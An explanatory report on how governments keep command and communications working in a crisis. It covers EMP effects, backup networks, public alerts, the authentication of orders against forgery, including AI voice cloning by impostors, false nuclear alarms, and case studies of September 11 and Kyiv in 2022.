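- **E1** lasts less than a millionth of a second. It induces sudden high voltages in wires and circuit boards, and can damage them before an ordinary surge protector reacts.
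- **E2** resembles the effect of nearby lightning, which many systems already have protection against.
- **E3** lasts for seconds or minutes. It drives currents through power lines and other very long conductors, much as a solar storm does.

Glass fibre carries no such current, but the amplifiers and switches along a fibre route need electricity and can be damaged. The usual protection is a metal enclosure around the equipment, with filters on every wire that enters it. Designing this protection into a new building costs much less than adding it later.

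The best evidence from real explosions is more than 60 years old. In July 1962 the United States set off a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific. In Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, the explosion put out some 300 street lights, set off burglar alarms and broke a telephone company's microwave link. Most of Hawaii's street lights stayed on, so people who doubt the danger can cite this test too. That October a smaller Soviet explosion over Kazakhstan disabled about 570 kilometres of overhead telephone line. Neither test shows much about how today's networks would fare, because microchips are more delicate than the valves and relays of 1962, while fibre has replaced much of the copper wire that picked up the pulse.

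Laboratory tests provide some of the missing evidence. A commission that Congress set up to study electromagnetic pulse attacks exposed communications equipment to simulated pulses. It reported in 2008 that an attack would disrupt or damage a "functionally significant fraction" of civilian telecommunications electronics in the exposed area, and it expected calls to overwhelm the surviving network. It also reported that telephone sites typically had between 4 and 72 hours of backup power. After that they would need mains electricity or a fuel delivery, so the length of the power outage would matter more than the initial damage.

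Experts disagree about how badly a pulse would damage the grid. The Electric Power Research Institute concluded in 2019 that a single high-altitude explosion could black out several states but would probably not destroy large numbers of the big transformers that take years to replace. Peter Pry, formerly the commission's chief of staff, attacked the study and argued that a pulse could cause a blackout lasting a year or more. The two sides assumed different field strengths, since governments keep the best data secret, and they disagree about how well tests on single devices predict what a whole grid will do. The institute's study is the more detailed piece of engineering, but the electricity companies that fund the institute would have to pay for any protection. Both sides expect the pulse to damage some of the electronics that control the grid and to cause a large blackout, which is enough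 to justify keeping more than three days of fuel for communications.

A high-altitude nuclear explosion would disrupt several backup links at once. It could make HF radio unusable over a wide area for hours, and the radiation it left in space could ruin low-orbit satellites over the following weeks. The protected satellites orbit much higher and use frequencies that recover sooner, and VLF signals still get through. An office with both HF radio and a low-orbit satellite telephone is well protected against a cut cable, but much less so against this kind of attack.

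### Civil telephones and amateur radio

Governors, hospitals and most civilian agencies mainly use the same networks as everyone else. In the United States, approved users can get priority on them. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service gives a user a code that moves a landline call to the front of the queue, and the Wireless Priority Service does the same for mobile calls. Another programme requires companies to repair the most important lines first. Priority calling helps when a network is working but crowded, but a priority call still fails if the local mobile mast has no power.

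On Christmas Day 2020 a man killed himself by blowing up a camper van outside an AT&T building in Nashville that held switching equipment for a wide area. The building lost mains power, its generators failed, and its batteries ran out some hours later. Emergency call centres in parts of Tennessee, Kentucky and Alabama then lost service, and air traffic controllers had to halt flights from Nashville's airport. FirstNet, a mobile network that AT&T runs for emergency services, also went down because much of its traffic passed through the same building.

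A network failure can also disable the tools needed to repair it. In July 2022, an error during an upgrade shut down the network of the Canadian company Rogers for about a day and cut off more than 12 million customers. Rogers' engineers relied on the failed network to reach their equipment, and many of their phones ran on it too. They had to find SIM cards from competitors before they could coordinate the repair. Even a cheap out-of-band channel, separate from the main network, would have saved hours.

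The government's main civilian backup is high-frequency (HF) radio. A federal programme called SHARES links stations belonging to hundreds of federal, state and private organisations, which agree to pass on one another's emergency messages. Volunteer amateur radio operators also relay messages in emergencies. In 2017, Hurricane Maria knocked out about 95 per cent of Puerto Rico's mobile phone sites, and the American Red Cross asked for up to 50 amateur operators to go to the island. The operators passed on lists of survivors and helped officials reach towns that had no telephones.

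Amateur radio operators are hard to eliminate because they are scattered, own different equipment and know how to repair it. But they are few and slow, they aren't allowed to use codes to hide what they are saying, and many local groups rely on hilltop repeaters that need mains power. They could report to a governor that a bridge is down, but they couldn't handle all the messages a government needs to operate.

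Attempts to make telephone companies hold more backup power have had mixed results. After Hurricane Katrina, the Federal Communications Commission ordered them to keep eight hours of backup power at mobile phone sites. The companies challenged the rule in court, the White House budget office rejected part of it, and it never took effect. In 2020 California required 72 hours of backup power in areas at high risk of wildfire. Even a site with three days of fuel would need 29 more deliveries to run for 90 days, and the depots that fill the tankers also need electricity to pump fuel.

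### Warning the public

Broadcasting is the cheapest way for a government to reach millions of people whose telephones have stopped working. In the United States, FEMA has equipped 77 radio stations to carry a message from the president after a disaster. Together they reach more than 90 per cent of the population. The stations have generators, stored fuel and backup links to FEMA, and some have shelters protected against electromagnetic pulse. Other stations pick up their broadcasts over the air and repeat the message, so an alert can spread across the country without the internet.

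The first nationwide test, in November 2011, showed that the chain as a whole was less reliable than its parts. A fault on one line fed the message back into itself, so many stations broadcast an echo or garbled speech, and some received nothing. FEMA has since held further tests and added an internet route. Alerts to mobile phones reach people faster and can be aimed at a single district, but they need working masts.

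Britain's Cold War warning system, HANDEL, sent the alarm to police stations over the circuits that carried the speaking clock, the telephone service that tells callers the time. A fault in a line used only during an attack could go unnoticed until then, but faults in these circuits showed up at once because people rang the clock all day. Sharing the circuits was also cheaper than laying new lines.

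A working alert system can still send a false warning. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and told everyone in the state that a ballistic missile was on its way. The agency knew within minutes that there was no missile, but took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because nobody had prepared one. The governor was slow to post the news on Twitter because he had forgotten his password. The delay came from a lack of preparation, so tougher transmitters wouldn't have shortened it.

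Listeners also need a radio, and for many households the one in the car is the only one that would still work after a few days without power, because it runs on the car's battery. Some manufacturers have left AM radio out of their electric cars because the motors interfere with it, and in 2023 seven former heads of FEMA warned that this could undermine the warning system.

### FORTRESS

In 2026 the Pentagon set out to reduce its dependence on civilian power and supplies through a programme called FORTRESS (Federal Operations for Resilience, Troop Resources, Energy, Supply and Survivability). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth began it on 30 September with a memo, *Establishment of FORTRESS America as a Department of War Program for the Defense of the American Homeland*. On 6 October his acquisition chief, Michael Duffey, ordered eight senior officials to start work. Vincent (2026) obtained Duffey's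 instructions and reported on them in *Pentagon memo outlines plan to operationalize new ‘FORTRESS America’ program office*. They cover five areas: energy, supply chains, reserves, the protection of bases, and space and radio links. The last two areas include hardened satellite links, better protection against jamming, and changes to command systems and plans for continuity of operations.

The FORTRESS programme will require military bases to function for at least 90 days without outside help, using their own electricity, fuel, water and communications. Cook (2026), in *What is FORTRESS?*, reports that this standard will apply to all major military sites in the continental United States. Hegseth promised in his speech announcing the programme that if an enemy took down the grid, "our command centers never go dark". Some sites may get portable nuclear reactors, large batteries and small grids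 that can disconnect from the public one.

For now this is mostly a plan. Cook found no clear cost or completion date. A senior defence official conceded that parts could take years, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called some of the goals "extremely ambitious". Still, 90 days is a sensible target. It is 30 times what California asks of telephone companies, and it would get a base through most of the blackouts expected by the two sides in the debate over electromagnetic pulse, though not the longest.

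Many calls would be between someone the plan covers and someone it doesn't. Ravi Chaudhary, a former air force official responsible for bases and energy, expects enemies to start with soft civilian targets such as public works. Many people who work on a base live in nearby towns and depend on them for water, fuel and news. A base commander with three months of electricity could call the governor's office and get no answer because the batteries at the local exchange had run out on the first day.

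## How can people tell a real order from a false one?

A base commander with a working radio can still receive an order from an impostor. Authentication, the fifth step of command, is meant to catch both impostors and altered orders. The recipient also needs to know that the order is new, since an enemy can record a genuine order and send it again later. Finally, the recipient needs to know that the sender still holds office, which no code can settle when two people each believe they are president.

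### Codes, seals and second people

The simplest method is a shared secret. An operator reads out a challenge from a printed table, and the caller has to give the matching reply. If the reply is two letters long, an impostor who guesses has one chance in 676 (26 × 26) of being right. A correct reply shows that the caller has the table, but an enemy who breaks into the line after the exchange can still give false orders. Modern equipment protects the message itself by computing a short tag from the secret and the words of the message. The recipient's equipment repeats the calculation, and if someone has changed "hold" to "fire", the tags won't match.

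With a shared secret, anyone who can check a message can also forge one. If 100 stations use the same table, an enemy who captures one station can impersonate the other 99. Giving each pair of stations its own secret limits the damage, but it takes 4,950 secrets (100 × 99 ÷ 2), and someone has to deliver and replace them all.

Sealed authenticators protect against undetected copying. The US military seals some codes inside opaque plastic, so nobody can read one without visibly breaking the case. A missile crew opens its authenticator only when an order arrives, and compares the code inside with the one in the order. The president carries a card that works similarly and identifies him to the officers who would pass on a nuclear order. If he loses it, the military can cancel the codes and issue new ones, but only if somebody reports the loss. General Hugh Shelton, a former chairman of the Joint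 Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his memoir that President Clinton's card was missing for months around 2000. According to Shelton, an aide kept telling the officers who came to check the card that the president was busy.

A two-person rule requires two people to act together, usually with separate keys or combinations. It stops one disloyal or mistaken officer from acting alone, but it doesn't prove where an order came from. If each officer has a one-in-100 chance of believing a forgery, and they judge it separately, the chance that both believe it is one in 10,000. If both hear the same convincing voice on the same loudspeaker, the chance stays close to one in 100. The remedy for this kind of common-cause failure is for each officer to check the order through a different channel.

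### Digital signatures

With digital signatures, the sender and recipient don't need to share a secret. The sender keeps a private key for signing messages and gives everyone else a public key that can only check them. A hundred stations need only a hundred pairs of keys, and an enemy who captures one station still can't forge an order from headquarters.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, gives an example that shows how strong the mathematics behind a signature has to be. In simplified form, the signer turns the message into a number and multiplies it by a secret number. If the message is 5 and the secret is 3, the signature is 15. With large numbers, a broken machine would almost never produce a correct signature by accident. But a spy who sees the message and its signature can divide 15 by 5 to find the secret. Practical signatures therefore rely on calculations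 that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed these exact words. The signer could be a thief, or the rightful owner acting under threat. The order could also be an old one that someone has resent, which is why Lamport and colleagues recommend numbering messages so that recipients can reject repeats.

Someone who steals a signing key can make forgeries that pass verification. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft traced to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to create false login credentials and read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The State Department discovered the intrusion when it noticed unusual activity in its logs. A government review board reported the next year that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

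After a key is stolen, its owner has to tell every recipient to stop trusting it, which is difficult when networks are down. Recipients also need a way to authenticate the warning, or an enemy could send a false one to persuade them to abandon a good key.

### Why two sides can never be certain

Even perfect signatures can't guarantee that a message arrives. A northern and a southern group of surviving ministers might want to transfer power at noon, but their only radio link sometimes fails. The northern group would stop giving orders and the southern group would start. If only one of them acted, the country would have two governments or none.

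The northern group proposes to step down at noon, but it won't do so until it knows that the message got through. The southern group replies but doesn't know whether its reply arrived, and without the reply the northern group will stay in power. The northern group can confirm that it received the reply, but then it doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. Every further confirmation has the same problem.

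Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, because the original version involves two generals who must attack together or lose. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) presents a proof that no finite number of messages is enough. Suppose a plan guaranteed a safe transfer after ten messages. The group that sends the tenth acts without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one group act alone, the other group must also act even if the tenth message is lost, so nine messages would be enough. The same argument removes the ninth message, then the eighth, and so on until none are left. The two groups would then have agreed on a time without ever communicating, which is impossible. Therefore, as *Common knowledge revisited* restates the result, a plan that never lets one group act alone must prevent either group from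 ever acting.

In practice, governments can accept a very small chance of failure. If each message has a 10 per cent chance of going astray and the northern group sends five copies, all five will be lost only once in 100,000 attempts (0.1⁵). This assumes that the failures are independent, but a jammer could block all five at once. Planners can also decide in advance which failure they would rather risk. If a short gap in government is safer than two rival governments, the northern group can step down at noon whatever happens, and the southern group can take over only if it has received the message.

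### When one of the participants is lying

Lamport and colleagues studied a harder case, in which messages arrive but some senders are traitors. The US army's missile defence command helped pay for the work because a faulty computer can behave like a traitor by sending different answers to different recipients.

A commander sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A good procedure has to meet two conditions:

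- All the loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they follow the order he sent.

No procedure can tell a real order from a false one among three people if one is a traitor and the messages are unsigned. Two situations involving the lieutenants, Ana and Ben, show why.

1. **Ben is the traitor.** The commander tells both lieutenants to attack. Ben lies to Ana that the commander told him to retreat. Ana has to attack, because the commander is loyal.
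2. **The commander is the traitor.** He tells Ana to attack and Ben to retreat. Ben truthfully tells Ana that his order was to retreat.

Ana hears the same thing in both situations, so she can't tell them apart and has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, Ben must retreat whenever the commander tells him to, whatever Ana reports. So when the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. More discussion won't help as long as the traitor keeps his story consistent.

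Adding a third lieutenant, Cara, solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, and then follows the majority of the three versions.

| Traitor | Commander's orders to Ana, Ben and Cara | What each loyal lieutenant ends up with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | Attack, attack, attack | Attack, attack and whatever Cara claims | Ana and Ben both attack |
| Commander | Attack, attack, retreat | Attack, attack, retreat | All three attack |

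A group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors, so it needs four for one traitor, seven for two and ten for three. Six people can't cope with two traitors. If they could, three generals could defeat a single traitor by each playing the parts of two of the six, which is impossible. Larger groups also have to exchange many more messages. The last round of the procedure alone can take 6 messages with four people, 120 with seven and 3,024 with ten.

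Unforgeable signatures make the problem much easier. Ben can no longer invent an order to retreat, because he can't sign it as the commander. If the commander sends contradictory orders, Ana and Ben can compare them, see his signature on both and conclude that he is the traitor. They then follow a default they agreed on earlier, such as retreating. Three people are now enough to handle one traitor. The method works for any number of traitors, as long as the loyal members can reach one another through other loyal members.

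An enemy who steals a loyal commander's signing key could send a second order that contradicts the first. The lieutenants would still all act the same way, but they would take their default action instead of following the commander's real order. The default therefore needs as much thought as the orders.

The four-person solution without signatures also assumes that everyone knows who sent each message. Lamport and colleagues point out that this requires fixed, direct lines. On a shared network such as the one Baran designed, a corrupted relay could impersonate other stations, so a majority of unsigned messages is much weaker evidence.

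### True senders, false warnings

Voting and signatures can ensure that everybody has the same report, but the report may still be wrong. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive. A technician had put a training tape into a NORAD computer by mistake, and the system sent the simulated attack across the nuclear command network. Checking the sender would not have exposed the error, because the warning did come from NORAD. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that officers contacted the radar sites, which could see no missiles. Low tensions with Moscow also made people sceptical.

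The alarm on 3 June 1980 was less convincing. The number of missiles on the screens went from 2 to 0 and then to 200, according to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning June 3 1980*. NORAD tested its lines by continually sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip had started turning some of the zeros into twos. There was another false alarm three days later, and some bomber crews started their engines, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

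One famous story about these alarms is doubtful. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes how an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report an attack during the November alarm. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned that the report was false. But the November alarm came at mid-morning in Washington, so the aide's call, if it took place, fits the June alarm better.

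Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), blamed the alarms on a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures. In 1985, the GAO told a congressional committee that the fix had cost more than $16 million. Its earlier report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, found that years of poor management were a deeper problem because they had left NORAD with computers unsuited to the job.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. Ground radars later confirmed that nothing was coming. The satellite's sensors had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

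The GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". An opinion article on the defence website Warrior Maven calls such claims greatly exaggerated. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate report cited in the article, found that nobody had ever convened a Missile Attack Conference, the most serious level of warning call. This is good evidence that the alarms stopped well short of a launch decision. However, a broken chip still led bomber crews to prepare for takeoff.

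The officers who caught these errors could check separate sensors, and the faults were accidents. A forger would choose a believable number of missiles, wait for a tense week and try to falsify the radar reports too.

### Salt Typhoon

Officials who doubt a message often check it by telephone. In 2024, American investigators revealed that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into the companies that carry those calls. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the group breached at least nine major US telecommunications and broadband providers, including Verizon and AT&T, and targeted the phones of leading politicians, among them Donald Trump.

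The FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that the hackers stole customers' call records, information about court-ordered surveillance, and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a later advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes how the hackers altered routers to keep their access for long periods, and warns that the stolen data could let Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements.

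The spying described in these accounts makes it easier to forge orders, although none of the accounts describes a forged order. Call records show whom an official trusts and when they usually talk, and a forger can imitate a voice from a recorded call. Someone who controls a router may also be able to delay or block messages, and to change those that are unencrypted. CISA (2024) told senior officials to assume that everything they sent by mobile device was at risk of "interception or manipulation".

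End-to-end encryption, in which only the two phones hold the keys, protects the contents of a message even on a compromised network. It can't help an official whose phone has been hacked, or one who is talking to an impostor.

The US government had some warning, because a June 2022 report for CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's telephone networks. CISA kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the breach. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one weakness the report identified, an old signalling protocol called SS7, for early reconnaissance but not to break in. Wyden may still be right about standards, because the 2025 advisory says the hackers had considerable success exploiting publicly known, avoidable weaknesses.

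An official who calls to check a suspicious order can't be sure who else is on the network, because intruders can be hard to remove. T-Mobile caught its intruders early, but its head of security and three colleagues finally cut the cable of a compromised system, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). A congressional investigation later found that three Chinese state-owned companies still had equipment and connections in American networks despite earlier crackdowns, and one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, 2026).

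### Imitating officials

Since at least 2023, impostors have posed as White House staff, cabinet members, members of Congress and senior state officials, according to the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025). In its first alert on the campaign, in May 2025, the FBI said that many of the targets were current or former senior officials themselves. The approach usually goes like this:

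1. The target gets a text, or a voice message made with AI, about a subject the target knows well.
2. The impostor quickly suggests moving to an encrypted app such as Signal.
3. After some conversation, perhaps about a meeting with the president, the impostor asks for money, a copy of a passport or an introduction to someone else.
4. Some impostors ask for an authentication code, which lets them copy the target's contact list and find more people to deceive.

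In July 2025 the State Department warned in a cable that someone had used AI to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor had contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress.

Criminals use similar methods. US authorities have accused three men of defrauding businesses of $129 million by impersonating chief executives and lawyers (Kapko, 2026, *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*). Cole (2026) reported in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* that scammers had also copied a sheriff's voice. Before the November midterms, the FBI warned about scammers impersonating candidates (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*). Soldiers have stricter procedures than most accounts departments, but someone forging orders would rely on the same mistake an accountant makes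 by transferring money because the boss seems to be on the phone.

Good forgeries also make people doubt genuine messages. "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything," a cybersecurity expert says in CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*. After an attack, the real president, exhausted and speaking over a poor line, might sound less authentic than an imitation.

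### When the device itself is a trap

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, bought pagers because it feared that Israel was using mobile phones to track its members. Israeli intelligence had secretly arranged to supply the pagers, with explosives hidden inside. On 17 September 2024, thousands of them blew up across Lebanon and in parts of Syria. The New York Times reported that they went off after receiving a message that seemed to come from Hezbollah's leaders. The next day, the group's hand-held radios exploded too. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands.

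Codes and signatures would not have helped Hezbollah, because Israel had altered its equipment before anyone sent a message on it. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport security scanners, which found nothing. Israel had also tampered with the radios Hezbollah kept as a backup, so those failed too. Even members whose equipment was sound then had reason to stop using it, which would have disrupted command further.

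A government can reduce this risk by buying from several suppliers, choosing some devices at random from ordinary stock and taking samples apart. This costs money, and devices from several suppliers may not work well together. Specially made secure phones are easier to manage, but buying them shows an enemy which factory is worth infiltrating.

### Checks that survive a perfect forgery

The FBI still advises people to look for distorted hands and listen for unnatural lags, though it admits that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify. These clues will become less useful as forgeries improve, so a dependable check has to work even against a perfect imitation. The delays listed below are rough estimates for people who have practised.

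| Check | Likely delay | How an attacker could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Prearranged phrase | A few seconds | Overhear it or steal the list |
| Question about something private | Less than a minute | Read the two people's earlier messages |
| Sealed code or digital signature | Seconds to a minute, with the equipment at hand | Steal the code, key or device |
| Callback on a second channel | 2 to 10 minutes, or longer if nobody answers | Control both channels |
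| Meeting in person, or a trusted courier | Hours | Block the route or recruit the courier |

A secret phrase is the simplest check, but people have to agree on it beforehand, preferably in person, and replace it after each use. They can also agree on a second phrase that means "someone is forcing me to say this", which a digital signature can't convey. Questions about private conversations need no preparation. ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* recounts how a Ferrari executive foiled an impostor in 2024 by asking about a book that his boss had recently recommended. This method is weaker against intruders like Salt Typhoon, who may have read the messages in which the boss recommended the book.

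A recipient who calls back to check an order should use a number they already have, because a number in the suspicious message may reach the forger. If the message came from a mobile phone, a call to another mobile may go through the same compromised phone company. A radio link or a separate landline is a better check, though it takes longer to set up.

Officials have to choose a check that suits the decision and the time available. If missiles may be seven minutes away, a five-minute callback uses most of that time, so nuclear commanders depend on codes they can check in seconds. Recognising a new president or shutting down a national network can usually wait ten minutes for a callback. When a government is deciding which of two rival leaders to obey, a meeting in person may be worth the delay.

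These rules work best if leaders announce them before a crisis and accept that they too must follow them. An impostor will often claim there is no time to check, and a real leader under attack may say the same. A junior officer who asks the president for the day's phrase needs to know nobody will punish him for it.

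## How did continuity plans work on September 11 and in Ukraine?

On 11 September 2001, officers at an American air defence centre received a genuine order from the vice-president but did not pass it to their pilots because they weren't sure what it required them to do. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, reconstructed that morning almost minute by minute. Ukraine's government faced a larger and longer attack in February 2022, when Russia invaded and tried to take Kyiv.

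### Where the leaders were on September 11

Al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners. Two hit the World Trade Center in New York, at 8:46 and 9:03, and a third hit the Pentagon at 9:37. The passengers of the fourth, United 93, fought back as it headed for Washington, and it crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03.

| Time | President Bush | Vice-President Cheney | Defence Secretary Rumsfeld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:03 | At a school in Florida | In his White House office | At the Pentagon |
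| 9:37 | In a motorcade to the airport | Entering the tunnel to the White House shelter | At the Pentagon, then in its car park helping rescuers |
| 10:03 | In the air, with no fixed destination | In the shelter | Back inside, about to speak briefly to Bush |
| 10:31 | Flying west to Louisiana | In the shelter | In the Pentagon's command centre |

Bush could not reach Rumsfeld for part of the morning, and his line to Cheney's shelter kept cutting off. *Commission Meeting with the President and Vice President of the United States* (Zelikow, 2004) records Bush's exasperation at these failures. His press secretary, Fleischer, recalls in *‘You're authorized to go to DEFCON 3’* that the president's plane had no satellite television, so the news faded out over rural areas.

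The most damaging communication gap was between the military and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs civilian air traffic control and was the only agency tracking the hijackings. The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each started a conference call, but none included the right people from both the FAA and the military before 10:00. Operators trying to add the FAA to the Pentagon's call had equipment problems and trouble finding secure telephone numbers. An FAA official joined at 10:17, but had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the agency's decision-makers. The Week's *Inside the Holy Grail of 9/11 documents*, which describes transcripts of the call, adds that the FAA's secure line was some distance from the room where its information was arriving.

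### The shoot-down order

Only the president or the defence secretary could order the military to shoot down an airliner. Bush and Cheney both remembered a call, soon after Cheney reached the shelter, in which Bush gave permission. The Commission found no written record of it, and neither Cheney's wife nor his chief of staff, who were both taking notes nearby, recorded one. The later steps are better documented:

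1. Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide told Cheney that a hijacked plane was 80 miles away, and Cheney authorised fighters to engage it. The plane was United 93, which had already crashed.
2. Between 10:14 and 10:19, an officer at the White House repeatedly told the Pentagon that fighters could engage aircraft they had confirmed as hijacked.
3. At 10:18 Cheney telephoned Bush, at an aide's suggestion, and Bush confirmed the order.
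4. At 10:31 a general at NORAD, the air defence command, had his staff send the order out by instant message.
5. Officers at the air defence centre for the north-east read the message but did not pass it to the pilots over Washington and New York. Those pilots had instructions only to identify aircraft.

The Commission estimated that United 93 would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if it had not crashed. The shoot-down order reached the air defence centre 8 to 18 minutes too late, and the centre did not pass it to the pilots. At 10:39 Cheney mistakenly told Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and, as he understood it, had already shot down a couple of aircraft.

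Another group of fighters did have permission to shoot, and NORAD didn't know. The Secret Service had asked the Air National Guard at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, to send up jets. An agent relayed instructions by phone from a colleague at the White House, who said they came from Cheney. The Guard's commander told his pilots to decide for themselves whether to fire. The two who took off at 10:42 had only training ammunition, and one of them, Heather Penney, later said they had planned to ram an airliner. Bush first learned that the Secret Service had launched these jets when the Commission told him in 2004.

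The Andrews order travelled faster because it bypassed the chain of command, but it was much easier to forge. The Guard's commander had only one agent's report of what another agent had said. An impostor who had the right telephone number and sounded convincing might have sent armed jets over the capital.

Poor information was a bigger problem than slow orders. NORAD had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacking and no useful notice of the other three. More than half an hour after American 11 hit the north tower, the FAA reported that it was heading for Washington, and NORAD sent fighters from Virginia to intercept it. At about 10:30, people in the shelter heard that another hijacked aircraft was only 5 to 10 miles away, and Cheney again gave the order to shoot. The aircraft turned out to be a medical helicopter. If his orders had reached armed pilots within seconds, the pilots might have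 killed its crew.

Ben Sliney, the FAA's national operations manager, made the day's most successful decision. At about 9:45 he ordered every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before, and about 4,500 aircraft landed safely. Sliney had far less authority than Bush or Cheney, but unlike them he ran the centre that was collecting reports from across the country and could speak directly to the people who would carry out his order.

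### What the continuity plan achieved

At 9:59, 73 minutes after the first crash, the White House asked for continuity of government measures. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, told ABC News that "the entire continuity-of-government program was activated". Helicopters took congressional leaders to Mount Weather, the Cold War shelter in Virginia, according to ABC News' *Key Leaders Whisked to Secure Sites* (2001). The Secret Service also tried to move Cheney, but he refused. *This is not a test* quotes him explaining that leaving would have broken up the communications he had established.

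Parts of the emergency response interfered with each other. The FAA's grounding order initially applied to the helicopters meant to evacuate senior officials. Three airborne command posts took off, but The Week reports that the Pentagon had trouble keeping them connected, and the airspace closure left one circling over Virginia. The military probably had more of these aircraft ready than usual because it had scheduled a nuclear command exercise for that day.

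Memories of the president's flight are unreliable. Fleischer recalls the plane zigzagging at 45,000 feet under an old Cold War evacuation plan. According to oredigger61's *9-11*, air force radar records show that the plane flew directly to Louisiana at 39,000 feet and had no fighter escort until just before landing.

Cheney, who had rehearsed for nuclear war in the 1980s, thought the process had worked "pretty well". General Richard Myers, the second most senior US officer at the time, testified that the military had carried out the plan "very well", as RFE/RL reported. Both men had helped carry out the plan, and little independent evidence is available to check their verdicts. The 9/11 Commission's *Notes* state that the commission did not investigate the continuity plans, except where necessary to follow what key officials did. According to the National Archives, the records of the commission's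 interviews with Clarke and with Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had not yet been released in 2026.

The public record shows that the plan separated the president, vice-president and speaker within a few hours on September 11. Bush and Cheney both survived, so it is unknown whether a successor could have governed. The Washington Post reported in March 2002 that about 100 senior officials had been taking turns to live and work at secret sites since the attacks. Several congressional leaders said nobody had told them.

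Protecting Bush also kept him from being seen in charge. He wanted to go straight back to Washington, and complained that Americans would want to know "where their dang president is". His advisers opposed it, partly because there were so many false alarms. One was a warning that "Angel", the code name for the president's plane, would be the next target. The use of the code name made the threat look like the work of an insider, so the air force posted a guard to keep people out of the cockpit. The Secret Service traced the warning to a misunderstanding in the White House Situation Room, where someone had apparently replaced "Air Force One" with the code name. A forger who knew the code name could have caused the same alarm.

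Bush spoke briefly at the school and recorded a statement in Louisiana. The 9/11 Commission's *Wartime* describes how he finally overruled his aides and flew back to Washington. He addressed the country from the White House at 8:30 p.m., nearly 12 hours after the first crash.

### Kyiv in February 2022

The American and British governments warned Ukraine for months about a Russian invasion. President Volodymyr Zelensky and most European governments dismissed the warnings, according to a Guardian investigation summarised in *How CIA and MI6 warned of Russian invasion*. Ukrainska Pravda's *The three longest days of February* (2022) describes the two days before the invasion. On the evening of 22 February, Oleksii Danilov, the head of the security council, told Zelensky that foreign partners believed his life was in grave danger. Zelensky thanked him and went to another meeting. The head of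 military intelligence, Kyrylo Budanov, warned party leaders that Russia might attack Kyiv, but other senior officials seemed almost irritated by his briefing. Parliament approved a state of emergency just before 10 p.m. on 23 February, about seven hours before the first missiles hit Kyiv.

Meanwhile, the armed forces were secretly spreading out their ammunition, moving helicopters into fields and relocating air defences. Ukrainska Pravda reasons that Zelensky must have known about preparations on this scale. His public calm may therefore have been partly an act, and Ukrainian officials have since said he wanted to prevent panic. Or he may have let the army prepare for a war he didn't expect. Either way, the army could prepare without politicians agreeing that an attack was coming.

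On the first day of the invasion, Russian airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv. Ukrainian resistance and shelling kept Russia from flying in the larger force meant to follow. The military told Zelensky that Russian teams had parachuted into the city to kill or capture him and his family, according to The Week's *Volodymyr Zelenskyy refused evacuation as Russian hitmen ‘parachuted’ into Kyiv*. This was a wartime warning, and the number of teams is unclear. Zelensky has since said that people died at his office during one attempt on his life, according to Online.UA's *Attempted attack on Zelensky. People killed in the President's Office*.

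The defence of the government district was largely improvised. The guards handed out automatic rifles and had no concrete blocks to close the street. British and American forces offered to evacuate Zelensky so he could set up a government in exile, but he refused.

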